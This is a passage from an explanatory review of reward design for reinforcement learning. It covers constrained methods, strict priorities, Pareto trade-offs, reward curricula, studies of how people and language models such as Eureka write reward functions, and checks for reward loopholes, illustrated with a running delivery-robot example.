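OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a later set of benchmark tasks, found that ordinary multiplier methods did "surprisingly better than CPO". *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, also found multiplier methods the safest overall. CPO and its relatives kept more of the reward but were less safe on robots with many joints. Multiplier methods struggled to learn the task at all on robot arms.

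### What an average limit permits

A limit on expected cost does not control how the cost is spread over runs. The delivery robot that takes the short route half the time crashes on 5% of all runs, but a parcel sent by the short route has a 10% risk of a crash.

*Saute RL* measured the spread for a simulated car that had to reach goals while avoiding hazards. These are some of its results during training.

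| Method | Task score | Average cost | Cost that 10% of runs reach | Cost that 1% of runs reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.96 | 19.88 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.75 | 53 | 73 |
| Damped multiplier (PID) | 2.91 | 13.72 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 2.81 | 0.22 | 0 | 0 |

The damped multiplier had a lower average safety cost than no constraint, but a higher cost in its worst runs. Sauté, the paper's own method, includes the remaining safety budget in the state, so the agent can become more careful within a run as the budget shrinks. It lowered the task score by about 5%. The table covers only one task, and Sauté's developers tuned the rival methods.

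### Penalties and multipliers on a heavy robot

A well-tuned fixed penalty can be safer than an ordinary multiplier. Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong compared several methods on a simulated 60 kg four-legged robot that had to walk forwards without tilting more than about 10 degrees. They chose each method's settings by search and trained each method at least ten times.

| Method | Violations during training | Final speed |
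|---|---|---|
| Speed reward only | Estimated 85% probability | 0.6 m/s |
| Fixed penalty | 3 in 25,000 steps | About 0.3 m/s |
| Ordinary multiplier | Estimated 2% probability | Not compared here |
| CRPO | 0 in 25,000 steps | About 0.3 m/s |
| ROGER | 1 in 50,000 steps | 0.6 m/s |

ROGER is their own method. It reduces the weight on speed as the robot approaches the tilt limit and gives that weight to the tilt penalty instead. With one penalty, the weight on speed is 1 − (tilt/limit)², using a cautious estimate of the tilt. Halfway to the limit, speed still has a weight of 0.75. At the limit its weight is 0, and the robot learns only to tilt less. The weights respond within a single stride, whereas an ordinary multiplier needs many updates to grow from zero. (The paper describes ROGER's speed as 50% higher than that of the fixed penalty, but its rounded figures differ by a factor of two.)

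The researchers then trained a physical robot from scratch in five trials of about an hour each. They attached a wheeled frame with slack ropes in case it fell, but it never did, and it stayed within the tilt limit. ROGER works best when good behaviour lies well inside the limits and small changes have only small effects on the robot. On a simulated one-legged hopper, which tips over easily, ROGER reduced violations but couldn't rule out falls.

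A badly chosen fixed penalty can be much worse than no penalty. In *Multi-agent Robust and Optimal Policy Learning for Data Harvesting* (2025), a team of agents had to collect data and finish at set locations. Teams that learned with a multiplier took about 18 steps on average, those with no penalty for failing took 28, and those with a large fixed penalty took 106. The study reports only one large penalty, so a smaller one might have done better.

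### Limits that end the episode

Some robot designers enforce a limit by ending the episode with a certain probability when the robot breaks that limit, which lowers the future reward it can expect. This method needs no multiplier, but it can weaken the penalties that remain in the reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) explains that the algorithm scales down the whole reward, including those penalties, by the probability of ending.

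Suppose a robot at the limit receives a penalty of 0.8 for power. Pushing past the limit raises the penalty to 1.4, but it also brings a 50% chance of ending the episode, so only half the penalty counts, which is 0.7. The robot gets a smaller power penalty on top of whatever advantage it gained by breaking the limit. The paper fixes this by turning every penalty into a reward for the opposite behaviour, such as a bounded reward for using little power, because scaling down a reward lowers the robot's total reward instead of raising it.

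### Strict priority

Some goals may seem too important to trade against others. Under strict, or *lexicographic*, priority, the agent compares policies on the first goal and uses the second only to break ties. If avoiding crashes comes first, the safe route and standing still tie at zero crashes, and both beat the short route. The safe route then wins the tie because it has the higher return at any step penalty k, so a designer who raises k to hurry the robot can't accidentally send it down the short route.

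But this works only because the safe route has no risk of a crash. If it had a 0.1% chance of a crash on the last step, standing still would be the better policy and the robot would never deliver anything, which few people mean when they say that safety comes first. At k = 0.6, a designer would need a crash penalty of about 64,000 to get the same result from a weighted sum.

The obvious fix, treating small differences as ties, can leave the robot with no best policy. Suppose three routes have crash rates of 0%, 4% and 8%, the riskier routes are faster, and crash rates within 5 percentage points of each other count as ties. The 4% route beats the 0% route on speed, and the 8% route beats the 4% route the same way. But the 0% route beats the 8% route on safety, so every route loses to another.

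A fixed threshold avoids the circle. The robot first has to bring its crash rate down to, say, 5%, and only then maximises its return, which turns the priority back into a constraint. But the robot still has to measure its crash rate, and a policy with a true crash rate of exactly 5% will crash more than five times in 100 runs about 38% of the time. An algorithm that checks the threshold after every 100 runs would therefore often stop maximising return because of bad luck.

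CRPO, one of the methods in the quadruped comparison, uses this kind of switch. When the cost exceeds the limit by more than a set tolerance, it updates the policy only to reduce the cost; otherwise, it updates the policy to increase reward. The robot trained with CRPO never broke the limit, but it walked half as fast as the one trained with ROGER. In an earlier study that Srisuchinnawong and Manoonpong cite, a four-legged robot trained with CRPO had about 960 violations per 1,000 episodes. They note that the method's success depends on the tolerance, so the designer has to tune that instead of a weight.

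### Compromises that a sum can't reach

With constraints or priorities, the designer has to settle on a single answer before training. The designer can instead look at the trade-offs first. The *Pareto front* is the set of results that the Pareto-optimal policies achieve, so moving along it to improve on one goal always means doing worse on another.

A designer might hope to trace the whole front by trying every possible set of weights. Suppose the yard has a third route.

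| Route | Steps | Crash rate | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 10 | 0% | 10 − 10k |
| Middle | 9 | 4% | 9.6 − 9k − 0.04c |
| Short | 6 | 10% | 9 − 6k − 0.1c |

If the robot has to stick to one route, all three are on the front, because each faster route is also riskier. The middle route beats the safe one only if k is above 0.4 + 0.04c, and beats the short one only if k is below 0.2 + 0.02c. The first threshold is always twice the second, so no combination of step penalty and crash penalty makes the middle route best.

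On a graph of steps against crash rate, the weights in a weighted sum set a direction, and the best route is the one furthest in that direction. Changing the weights can switch the best route from the safe one to the short one, but it can never select the middle route, which lies on the worse side of the straight line joining the other two.

Whether this matters depends on what people care about. A robot that takes the short route on 40% of runs and the safe route on the rest crashes 4% of the time, like the middle route, and averages 8.4 steps. If only averages matter, this mixture beats the middle route, so using the weighted sum loses nothing of value. But suppose the customer collects the parcel at step 9. The middle route delivers it by then on 96% of runs, while the mixture does so on only 36% because the safe route is always too late.

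A limit on the crash rate can make the middle route the best choice. If the robot must use a single route and crash on at most 5% of runs, then at k = 0.6 the middle route returns 4.2 before any crash penalty, and the safe route returns 4. Learning the middle route with a multiplier is harder, because at each moment the multiplier method is still optimizing a weighted sum. Ramirez and colleagues give a small mathematical example with a dent of this kind, in which every fixed penalty leads to one extreme or the other. The plain multiplier method doesn't converge in that example, but with damped updates it found the right compromise at every limit they tested.

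The designer could also put the deadline in a reward term by rewarding only deliveries that arrive by step 9. The middle route can then have the highest weighted sum, but the designer has to know the deadline beforehand.

### One policy for many weights

Training a separate policy for each set of weights takes a lot of compute. The designer can use less by training a single policy on many sets of weights, with the weights as an extra input. The designer then picks a set after seeing how the robot behaves with each.

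The reward-conditioned method that Nauman and colleagues published in 2026 does this without collecting extra experience. The agent acts on the designer's main weights throughout, but it stores each reward component separately, so it can calculate what the same step would have earned with other weights. For instance, a delivery by the safe route counts as 9 at k = 0.1 and as 4 at k = 0.6. About half of the updates use the main weights. In one version, the other half use the main weights after each is multiplied by its own random factor between a quarter and four.

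Surprisingly, this improved performance on the main weights, raising the final score by around 10% across 23 simulated control tasks. A small network didn't improve, presumably because it had too little capacity to represent the returns for so many rewards. Performance dropped considerably when the network had to learn without information about which reward it was learning from.

In a related version, the additional rewards came from other tasks, such as standing or crawling for a robot learning to walk. Their effects, measured by leaving out one reward at a time, ranged from a 5% loss to a 10% gain. The rewards least similar to the main one tended to help most, which suggests that conflicting rewards do less harm when the agent can tell them apart. The correlation was moderate (−0.41 over 48 pairs of tasks) and doesn't establish the cause.

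The method also made behaviour adjustable after training. Nauman and colleagues tested trained agents on running at different speeds, hopping at different heights and using less effort. The agents averaged 0.58 on these alternative goals, compared with 0.26 for agents trained on a single reward. Scores were lower for goals further from the main one. This is expected, because an agent that practises for only one goal rarely visits the states that matter for a very different one. For example, a delivery robot that has settled on the safe route at k = 0.1 gathers little new experience of the short one.

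A rival method that also explored for the alternative goals did slightly better on them and worse on the main one. So designers who want a choice of behaviours have to use some of the agent's training experience to explore for the alternatives. If the policy's inputs are only the weights of a linear sum, even a perfectly trained policy has no setting that produces the middle route.

### Adding terms later

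A schedule keeps the weighted sum but changes it during training. In 2024, Freitag and colleagues tested a two-stage curriculum that begins with the task reward alone and adds the other terms once the agent has learned something. It mostly matched or beat training on the full sum from the start, and it helped most when the added penalty was large enough to interfere with learning.

The agent stores every step with both rewards, so it can reuse its early experience after the switch. It has one network that chooses actions and another that estimates their value. The agent switches automatically to the reward with penalties once the first network has chosen actions that the second rates highly enough for 20,000 steps. In most of the 15 simulated tasks, the switch happened within the first 400,000 of 2 million steps. The runs that never switched were the ones that had failed to learn the task.

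Freitag and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered, using three tasks where it had worked. Erasing the networks at the switch removed much of the benefit, while erasing the stored experience made little difference. The agents therefore gained mainly from starting the second stage with a policy that already worked. Switching after an eighth, a third or half of the training worked better than training without a curriculum, so the exact timing isn't critical in these tasks. The automatic switching rule was among the best in each case.

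They tried eight weights on the extra terms with their simulated mobile robot. The better of two learning algorithms kept a high success rate at all eight. It switched to the second stage after about 477,000 of 1 million steps, while the other switched after 170,000. A longer first stage may help, but the algorithms also differ in other ways. The team had also tried a collision penalty but dropped it because it mostly discouraged exploration and didn't improve the final policies.

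The automatic rule needs a threshold, which the researchers set at −50 for the control tasks and at −6 or −20 for the mobile robot, depending on the algorithm. They acknowledge that the choice of threshold strongly affects the result. Some policies that succeeded in the first stage also got worse in the second.

Learning the task first also worked better in the robot-arm experiments described earlier, from *Decoupling Task and Behavior* by Freitag, Åkesson and Chehreghani (2026). However, that paper cites a study by Pathare and colleagues that added reward terms in three stages and found this curriculum largely ineffective.

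Many designers raise the penalties gradually instead of all at once. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which trains walking policies for robots of different shapes, multiplies 19 penalties by a coefficient between 0 and 1. It also replaces any negative total with zero before adding a small bonus for staying upright, so a robot that still walks badly doesn't earn more by falling over. But once the penalties outweigh the reward for following commands, making them larger no longer lowers the robot's reward. The paper doesn't compare this schedule with fixed weights, so it doesn't show how much the schedule helps.

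Shaping rewards need the opposite schedule, in which the designer removes a hint after the agent has learned from it. Once the delivery robot's bonus for stepping forward falls below the step penalties of a loop, walking straight to the goal is the best policy again, but a robot that has already learned to loop still has to discover this. Fading can also fail in the other direction, as it did for PIES in Montezuma's Revenge. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem because the designer never has to remove it.

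Changing the weights on a schedule can't correct the final weights. If those weights score the short, dangerous route highest, a robot that learns delivery first may only find that route sooner.

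## How do people choose reward terms, and how can the choice be checked?

Most designers choose reward terms by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, change a term or a weight and train again. Knox and colleagues corresponded with researchers who had published driving papers, and all eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards described some version of this process. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their latest reward by trial and error.

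Papers report little about how their reward terms were chosen or checked. Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on driving and examined ten of them closely. Eight of those ten used shaping, but none of the eight separated it from the reward for outcomes, and only three reported the return their agents earned. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode.

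Trial and error is attractive because the designer keeps adjusting the reward until the agent behaves well. However, a reward tuned this way may work only with the algorithm, settings and training time used to tune it. For example, the humanoid reward suited PPO but not FastTD3.

### Five thousand rewards for one small task

Booth and colleagues measured this dependence in Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. An episode lasts 200 steps. The agent is hungry unless it ate on the last step. It can eat only when it is at the food and isn't thirsty. On each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The task metric is the number of steps on which the agent isn't hungry.

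A reward function here assigns a number to each of four conditions: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The task metric assigns them 0, 0, 1 and 1, respectively. The researchers let each number in the reward function take one of nine values from −1 to 1 and dropped combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten Q-learning agents on each for 2,000 episodes and ranked the reward functions by the total task metric over training. Then they changed the discount factor γ or the step size α and ranked the reward functions again.

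Neural networks take longer to train, so the comparison between algorithms used only 107 reward functions, all written by people in the study described below. The table shows how well the rankings agreed. *Kendall's tau* is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 for unrelated ones.

| Settings compared | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 | 0.07 |
| γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.5 | 0.04 |
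| γ = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 | 0.12 |
| α = 0.25 and α = 0.05 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 0.13 |
| PPO and DDQN | −0.04 |
| The other three pairs of algorithms | −0.08 to −0.01 |

If there are no ties, a tau of 0.12 means that 56% of reward pairs rank in the same order in both settings, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

Some individual rewards performed very differently when γ or the learning algorithm changed. Over 1,000 runs each, agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] averaged about 94,000 steps without hunger at γ = 0.8 and about 13,000 at γ = 0.99. With [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN scored 232,055 and A2C scored 107. When the researchers repeated that comparison with 30 runs, DDQN scored roughly 139,000 and A2C roughly 15,000. The gap was still large, but the most extreme of many noisy results is usually less extreme when repeated.

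The same noise probably lowered the correlations, since each score was an average of only ten runs. Ranking the rewards twice in the same setting would show how much the noise lowered them. The comparisons across discount factors also mix two effects, because changing γ can change which policy is best as well as how fast an agent learns it. The results for step size and algorithm are therefore clearer evidence of overfitting.

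The best rewards were surprisingly simple. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 was the task metric itself. For Q-learning at γ = 0.99, the best of the 5,196 was [−0.05, −0.05, 0.5, 0.5], which is the task metric multiplied by 0.55, minus 0.05 at every step. All episodes have the same length, so this rescaling doesn't change which policy is best. The small penalty for hungry steps may have encouraged exploration, like the step costs discussed earlier.

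### Scoring steps instead of totals

Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people an hour each to train the best agent they could on this task. They chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings. The paper calls them experts, though seven were advanced undergraduates and having taken a suitable course was enough to qualify. Any of the available algorithms could learn from the task metric alone, yet 97% of participants shaped the reward.

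The researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well on the task metric as any policy could. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 passed, so 53% of participants had written a reward that failed to encode the task.

One participant submitted [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1], which gives the most reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty. But an agent that stays at the water earns nearly 0.5 on every step. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the food is three steps from the water in the easiest layout and nine in the hardest. An agent that sets off to eat, and turns back whenever it becomes thirsty, averages about 0.6 per step in the easiest layout. In the hardest layout, it spends most of its time walking and often has to turn back before it reaches the food.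 It averages only about 0.4 there, so the best policy is to stay at the water and go hungry.

At some point, 83% of the participants scored each state by how good it seemed. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up or that how often the agent visits a state matters. As a simple precaution, a designer can multiply each state's reward by the number of steps the agent could spend there. Here, 200 steps at the water earn a total reward of about 100, which shows that drinking competes with eating.

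Booth and colleagues also report that 68% of participants overfitted their rewards, but that figure is 15 of the 22 people who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layout. They retrained all of each participant's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. They counted overfitting if, with at least one algorithm, an earlier reward beat the final one by more than 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, an average of only four steps per episode. One participant's final reward scored 1,031 with DDQN, while a reward they had abandoned scored 138,092.

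This test shows that people often discarded a reward that would have worked better elsewhere. It doesn't show that the final reward was better with the participant's own algorithm, which the paper's formal definition of overfitting also requires. Some participants may simply have chosen badly. The study also covers only one small task with a known metric.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the problem and once as a setting of the learning algorithm. Designers can then tune the second version without changing the standard they use to compare algorithms.

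### Eight checks

Knox and colleagues propose eight *sanity checks* for a reward function. The table applies them to the delivery robot.

| Check | Example of a failure in the yard |
|---|---|
| Does a term reward a method instead of an outcome, without a safe form of shaping? | A bonus for each step forward |
| Does the reward prefer a run that people agree is worse? | At k = 0.6 and c = 10, going over the drop returns −10.6 and standing still returns −60 |
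| Does it accept too much risk? | At the same weights, it accepts a crash rate of up to 12% to save four steps |
| Does the trained agent exploit a loophole? | Shuffling back and forth to collect the forward bonus |
| Is an outcome missing? | No penalty for damaging the parcel |
| Do two terms count the same outcome? | A battery penalty added to a step cost that already includes the battery |
| Did the designer tune the reward by watching the agent learn? | Raising k because the robot looked slow |
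| Is the description incomplete? | Omitting the 100-step limit |

Failing the check for shaping, preferences, risk or loopholes means the reward is flawed. Failing any of the other four checks is a warning that calls for a closer look. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when the designer is tuning a separate shaping reward, or when the agent's behaviour has taught people something new about what they want.

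To test for a loophole, the designer takes a run with the bad behaviour, edits it as little as possible to remove that behaviour, and compares the two returns. If the original run scores higher, the reward encourages the bad behaviour. Checks on preferences and risk don't need a trained agent. For example, comparing a crashed car with a parked one took only arithmetic, so the result can't depend on a learning algorithm.

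Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms need no further weights. Governments already price small changes in the risk of death. The US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per statistical life. But someone would still have to price outcomes such as a passenger's fear, and the price will depend on whom they ask.

In the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox also checks the discount factor by calculating how long a reward takes to shrink to a tenth of its value. For a car that makes ten decisions a second, this takes about 23 seconds at γ = 0.99 and nearly four minutes at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, an agent hardly considers a collision a minute away, whatever the weight on collisions.

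### Logging each term beside the task metric

A designer who records only the total reward can't tell whether the robot is getting better at the task or at collecting bonuses. With the earlier bonus of 0.5 per step forward, k = 0.1 and c = 10, a log of the delivery robot's training might look like this.

| Behaviour at checkpoint | Delivery | Step cost | Crash | Forward bonus | Total reward | Task return |
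|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes over the drop | 0 | −0.1 | −10 | 0 | −10.1 | −10.1 |
| Walks straight to the goal | 10 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Shuffles for 40 steps, then delivers | 10 | −5 | 0 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Shuffles for 90 steps, then delivers | 10 | −10 | 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 0 |

From the second checkpoint on, the total reward rises while the task return falls. The forward bonus accounts for the whole increase, so the designer knows which term to fix. For this reason, Knox recommends in a set of slides plotting the true return against the shaped return. The two returns can differ only if the designer has kept the shaping separate from the task reward.

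The share of parcels delivered would not have revealed the problem, because it is 100% at the last three checkpoints, so a designer also needs to log the delivery time. Metrics for real autonomous cars can be incomplete in a similar way. California requires companies to report how often a safety driver takes over or the car's autonomous mode switches off. Takeovers often prevent collisions, so a cautious safety driver can raise that figure while reducing the number of collisions.

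### A written reward as evidence

All of these methods treat the written reward as something to get right. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, instead treat it as evidence about what the designer wants. They assume that designers test a reward in some training environment and tend to choose one that produces good behaviour there. In symbols,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in training),

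where β measures how good the designer is at this. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the written reward to a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the true step penalty k is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6, c is 10, and the designer picks between a reward that produces the safe route and one that produces the short route. If k is 0.1, the safe route returns 9 and the short route 7.4, and with β = 1 the designer picks the safe-route reward 83% of the time. If k is 0.6, the returns are 4 and 4.4, and the designer picks the safe-route reward 40% of the time. A robot given a safe-route reward should therefore consider 0.1 about twice as likely as 0.6. With β = 10, which assumes a much more reliable designer, it should consider 0.1 about 56 times as likely. The robot should reach the same conclusion whether the designer wrote 0.1 or 0.3, because both produce the safe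 route.

The method is most useful when the robot meets something that wasn't in the training yard. Suppose the robot can take a six-step path across ice or a ten-step dry path. The yard had no ice, so the written reward contains no information about it. If the true weight on crossing ice is equally likely to be −5, 0 or 5, then at k = 0.1 the icy path returns 4.4, 9.4 or 14.4, and the dry path returns 9. The icy path is better on average, but a robot that plans for the worst case takes the dry one.

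Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a simulated world where the designer had thought of grass, dirt and a target but not lava. A robot that took the written reward literally often drove into the lava, while robots that combined the inference with worst-case planning mostly avoided it. In a harder version, the robot had no lava sensor and received only 50 raw measurements per square. The method still helped, but it did worse when the written reward depended on a classifier that could mistake lava for the target.

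Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a pot of gold. The experiments used simulated designers and small worlds where the robot could calculate a complete plan. The method can't recover a true reward that isn't among the possibilities it considers.

Booth and colleagues think their study supports this approach, since many rewards that worked in the easy layout failed in the hard one. But five of the 30 rewards failed even in the easy layout, and a robot that relied on one of those would start from bad evidence.

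### A separate reward for each environment

A reward usually has to work in many environments, and a change that improves the robot's behavior in one can worsen it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which designers write a separate reward for each environment. The robot then treats each reward as evidence of what the designer wants and combines the evidence by multiplying the probabilities.

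For example, the designer's reward for the original yard sends the robot along the safe route. With c = 10, that suggests k is below 0.5. In a second yard, a risky route saves eight steps but has a 1% chance of a crash at the end, and the designer's reward for that yard sends the robot along the risky route. This suggests that 8k is more than 0.01 × 20, so k is above 0.025. Together, the two rewards suggest that k is between 0.025 and 0.5, even if neither contains the right value. The robot then plans with the average of the rewards that remain possible.

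Ratner and colleagues tested the method with 30 people recruited online for a grid world and 60 for a simulated robot arm that had to move around a person, a vase and a table. Participants adjusted weights with sliders until the robot followed a displayed path. They did this both for all environments together and for each environment separately. On average across the two studies, designing separately took 51.4% less time, and participants rated it 84.6% higher for ease of use. It also reduced *regret*, here the true reward lost in new environments compared with the best path, by 69.8%.

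Part of the benefit might have come from the Bayesian inference rather than from designing the rewards separately, so the researchers applied the same inference to the jointly designed rewards. This reduced regret in the grid world, but separate design still did significantly better in both studies.

Further grid-world studies, with 80 participants each, found smaller gains, which disappeared in some conditions. Separate design helped most when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. It helped less with all five, because each environment was then as hard as the whole problem, and with only two, because both methods were easy. Separate design saved significant time with five environments but not with three, seven or nine, although it lowered regret in every case.

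These participants could see the path they were supposed to produce, whereas real designers often have to work out what they want while they write the reward, which may be the harder part. The robots also planned their paths directly, so participants didn't have to wait for an agent to learn or work out whether a bad result came from the reward or the training.

### From objectives to weights

In August 2026, Shi and Knox published a procedure that starts from a description of the task in ordinary language. The designer first asks "why?" repeatedly, as described earlier, and then finds something measurable for each basic objective that remains.

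The second step removes measurements that the reward doesn't need. The designer draws a graph with an arrow from each cause to its effects and gives each measurement a number that counts against selecting it. A measurement is *covered* if the designer selects it or if all of its direct causes are covered. In the yard, the number of steps might determine the customer's delay, so a term for steps covers delay. If battery use depends on both steps and the parcel's weight, steps alone don't cover it. Finding the set with the lowest total that covers everything is equivalent to a standard network-cutting problem, which computers solve quickly.

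The set of terms that is easiest to measure can still contain an overlap. Suppose steps are easy to measure, battery use is slightly harder, and delay and parcel weight are both much harder. The procedure then selects steps and battery use, although steps affect the battery. This overlap needn't distort the reward if the designer fits both weights together, but it would if the designer set them separately. A linear term can also lose information that the graph doesn't show. If the customer leaves after step 9, a fixed penalty per step doesn't capture the deadline, even though steps cause the delay.

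The third step fits the weights by asking people to choose between invented outcomes. Suppose the designer knows that a crash is as bad as some number of steps of delay between 0 and 160. The designer first asks whether a crash is worse than 80 steps. If the answer is yes, the designer asks about 120, and if the answer is then no, about 100. Three answers narrow the range from 160 steps wide to 20. With more terms, each question cuts through the middle of the set of weights that fit all earlier answers. The number of questions grows roughly in proportion to n log(n/ε), where n is the number of terms and ε is the permitted error.

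Shi and Knox prove that the selected measurements are the minimum-cost cover for the given graph, that the weights are consistent with every earlier answer, and that the number of questions stays within the bound. However, the procedure cannot detect a wrong answer, because some weights remain possible whichever way the person answers each question, so no contradiction ever arises. If somebody whose true figure is 105 steps answers the first question wrongly, the range becomes 0 to 80 and no later answer can restore 105.

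The paper reports no experiments, so it is unknown whether people can draw the causal graph, whether they answer questions about invented outcomes reliably, and whether agents learn well from the rewards. The procedure assumes that a linear reward is adequate. It is not designed for fast learning, but the designer can add shaping if the chosen terms give too little feedback. In slides that sketch an earlier version, Knox writes that there are no best practices for designing rewards yet.

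### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now design reward functions by trial and error. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 the source code of a simulated task and a short description of the goal, and asked it to write a reward function. Eureka trains an agent on each of 16 candidate reward functions, keeps the candidate whose agent scores best on the task metric, and asks GPT-4 to improve it. Each search trains 80 agents over five rounds, and the researchers ran the search five times for each task.

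Between rounds, GPT-4 receives a log of every reward term and the task metric at several points in training. If a term hardly changes, for instance, GPT-4 can rescale or replace it. This is the same kind of log as the delivery robot's.

The paper reports that Eureka's rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. In the detailed results, Eureka's rewards matched or beat the human rewards on all nine tasks in one collection and 15 of 20 in another. Those 24 tasks are 83% of the 29, so the 83% figure appears to include ties.

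A reward can score well even if one of its terms doesn't do what its name suggests. One reward printed in the paper includes a penalty for turning an object too fast. The penalty is zero up to a speed of 0.5, jumps to about 0.95 at a speed of 0.51 and then shrinks to 0.007 at 1.5. An agent can therefore avoid nearly all of the penalty by turning the object even faster. A designer who plotted the term before training would notice this.

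Eureka doesn't avoid overfitting to the learning algorithm. Its main comparison trained every final reward with the same version of PPO and the same settings used during the search. Those settings had originally been tuned for the human rewards, which makes Eureka's success more impressive, but the comparison didn't test whether Eureka's rewards would work with another algorithm. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a reward's success depends on the algorithm and its settings, and they present the detailed logs as a way to adapt the reward to both.

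Later systems mostly improve the search. *RF-Agent* (2026) organises the candidates in a tree. *R2E* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate language-model roles to explore new rewards, cautiously refine old ones and recombine the best. *RDA* (2026) examines images of the agent's behaviour, whereas Eureka uses numerical feedback. According to *RF-Agent*, methods of this kind still require repeated, compute-intensive training.

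Tests of these systems often keep Eureka's setup. *MLREF* (2026) takes the best of three complete searches and retrains an agent on the winning reward with five new random seeds, using Eureka's PPO settings. Retraining with new seeds can expose a reward that won through one lucky run, but not one that works only with those settings. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) reran a much smaller version of Eureka's search with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and also fixed the PPO settings before the search began. A stronger language model doesn't remove the problem, because the search still selects rewards that work with the only PPO settings it tries.

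*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one recent method that searches for the agent's observations and its reward together. This is closer to Booth and colleagues' suggestion to optimise the reward jointly with the other design choices. Researchers could test directly for overfitting by training new agents on the best few rewards from a search, using a second algorithm and a different discount factor, and checking whether the rewards still rank in the same order.

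A reward that suits only PPO does little harm if people want one working robot and judge it by a separate task metric, since they can repeat the search for reward terms after changing the algorithm. It does more harm if other researchers adopt the reward as a benchmark, because it will favour PPO in every comparison.

Some newer systems no longer have a separate metric. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) describes a system that derives its own performance measures from a written description and uses them to choose between rewards. The paper reports that the average candidate fails, so the system needs several runs to find a good one, and its choice is only as good as its measures. If those measures left out crashes, the system could choose a reward that ignores them and record it as a success.
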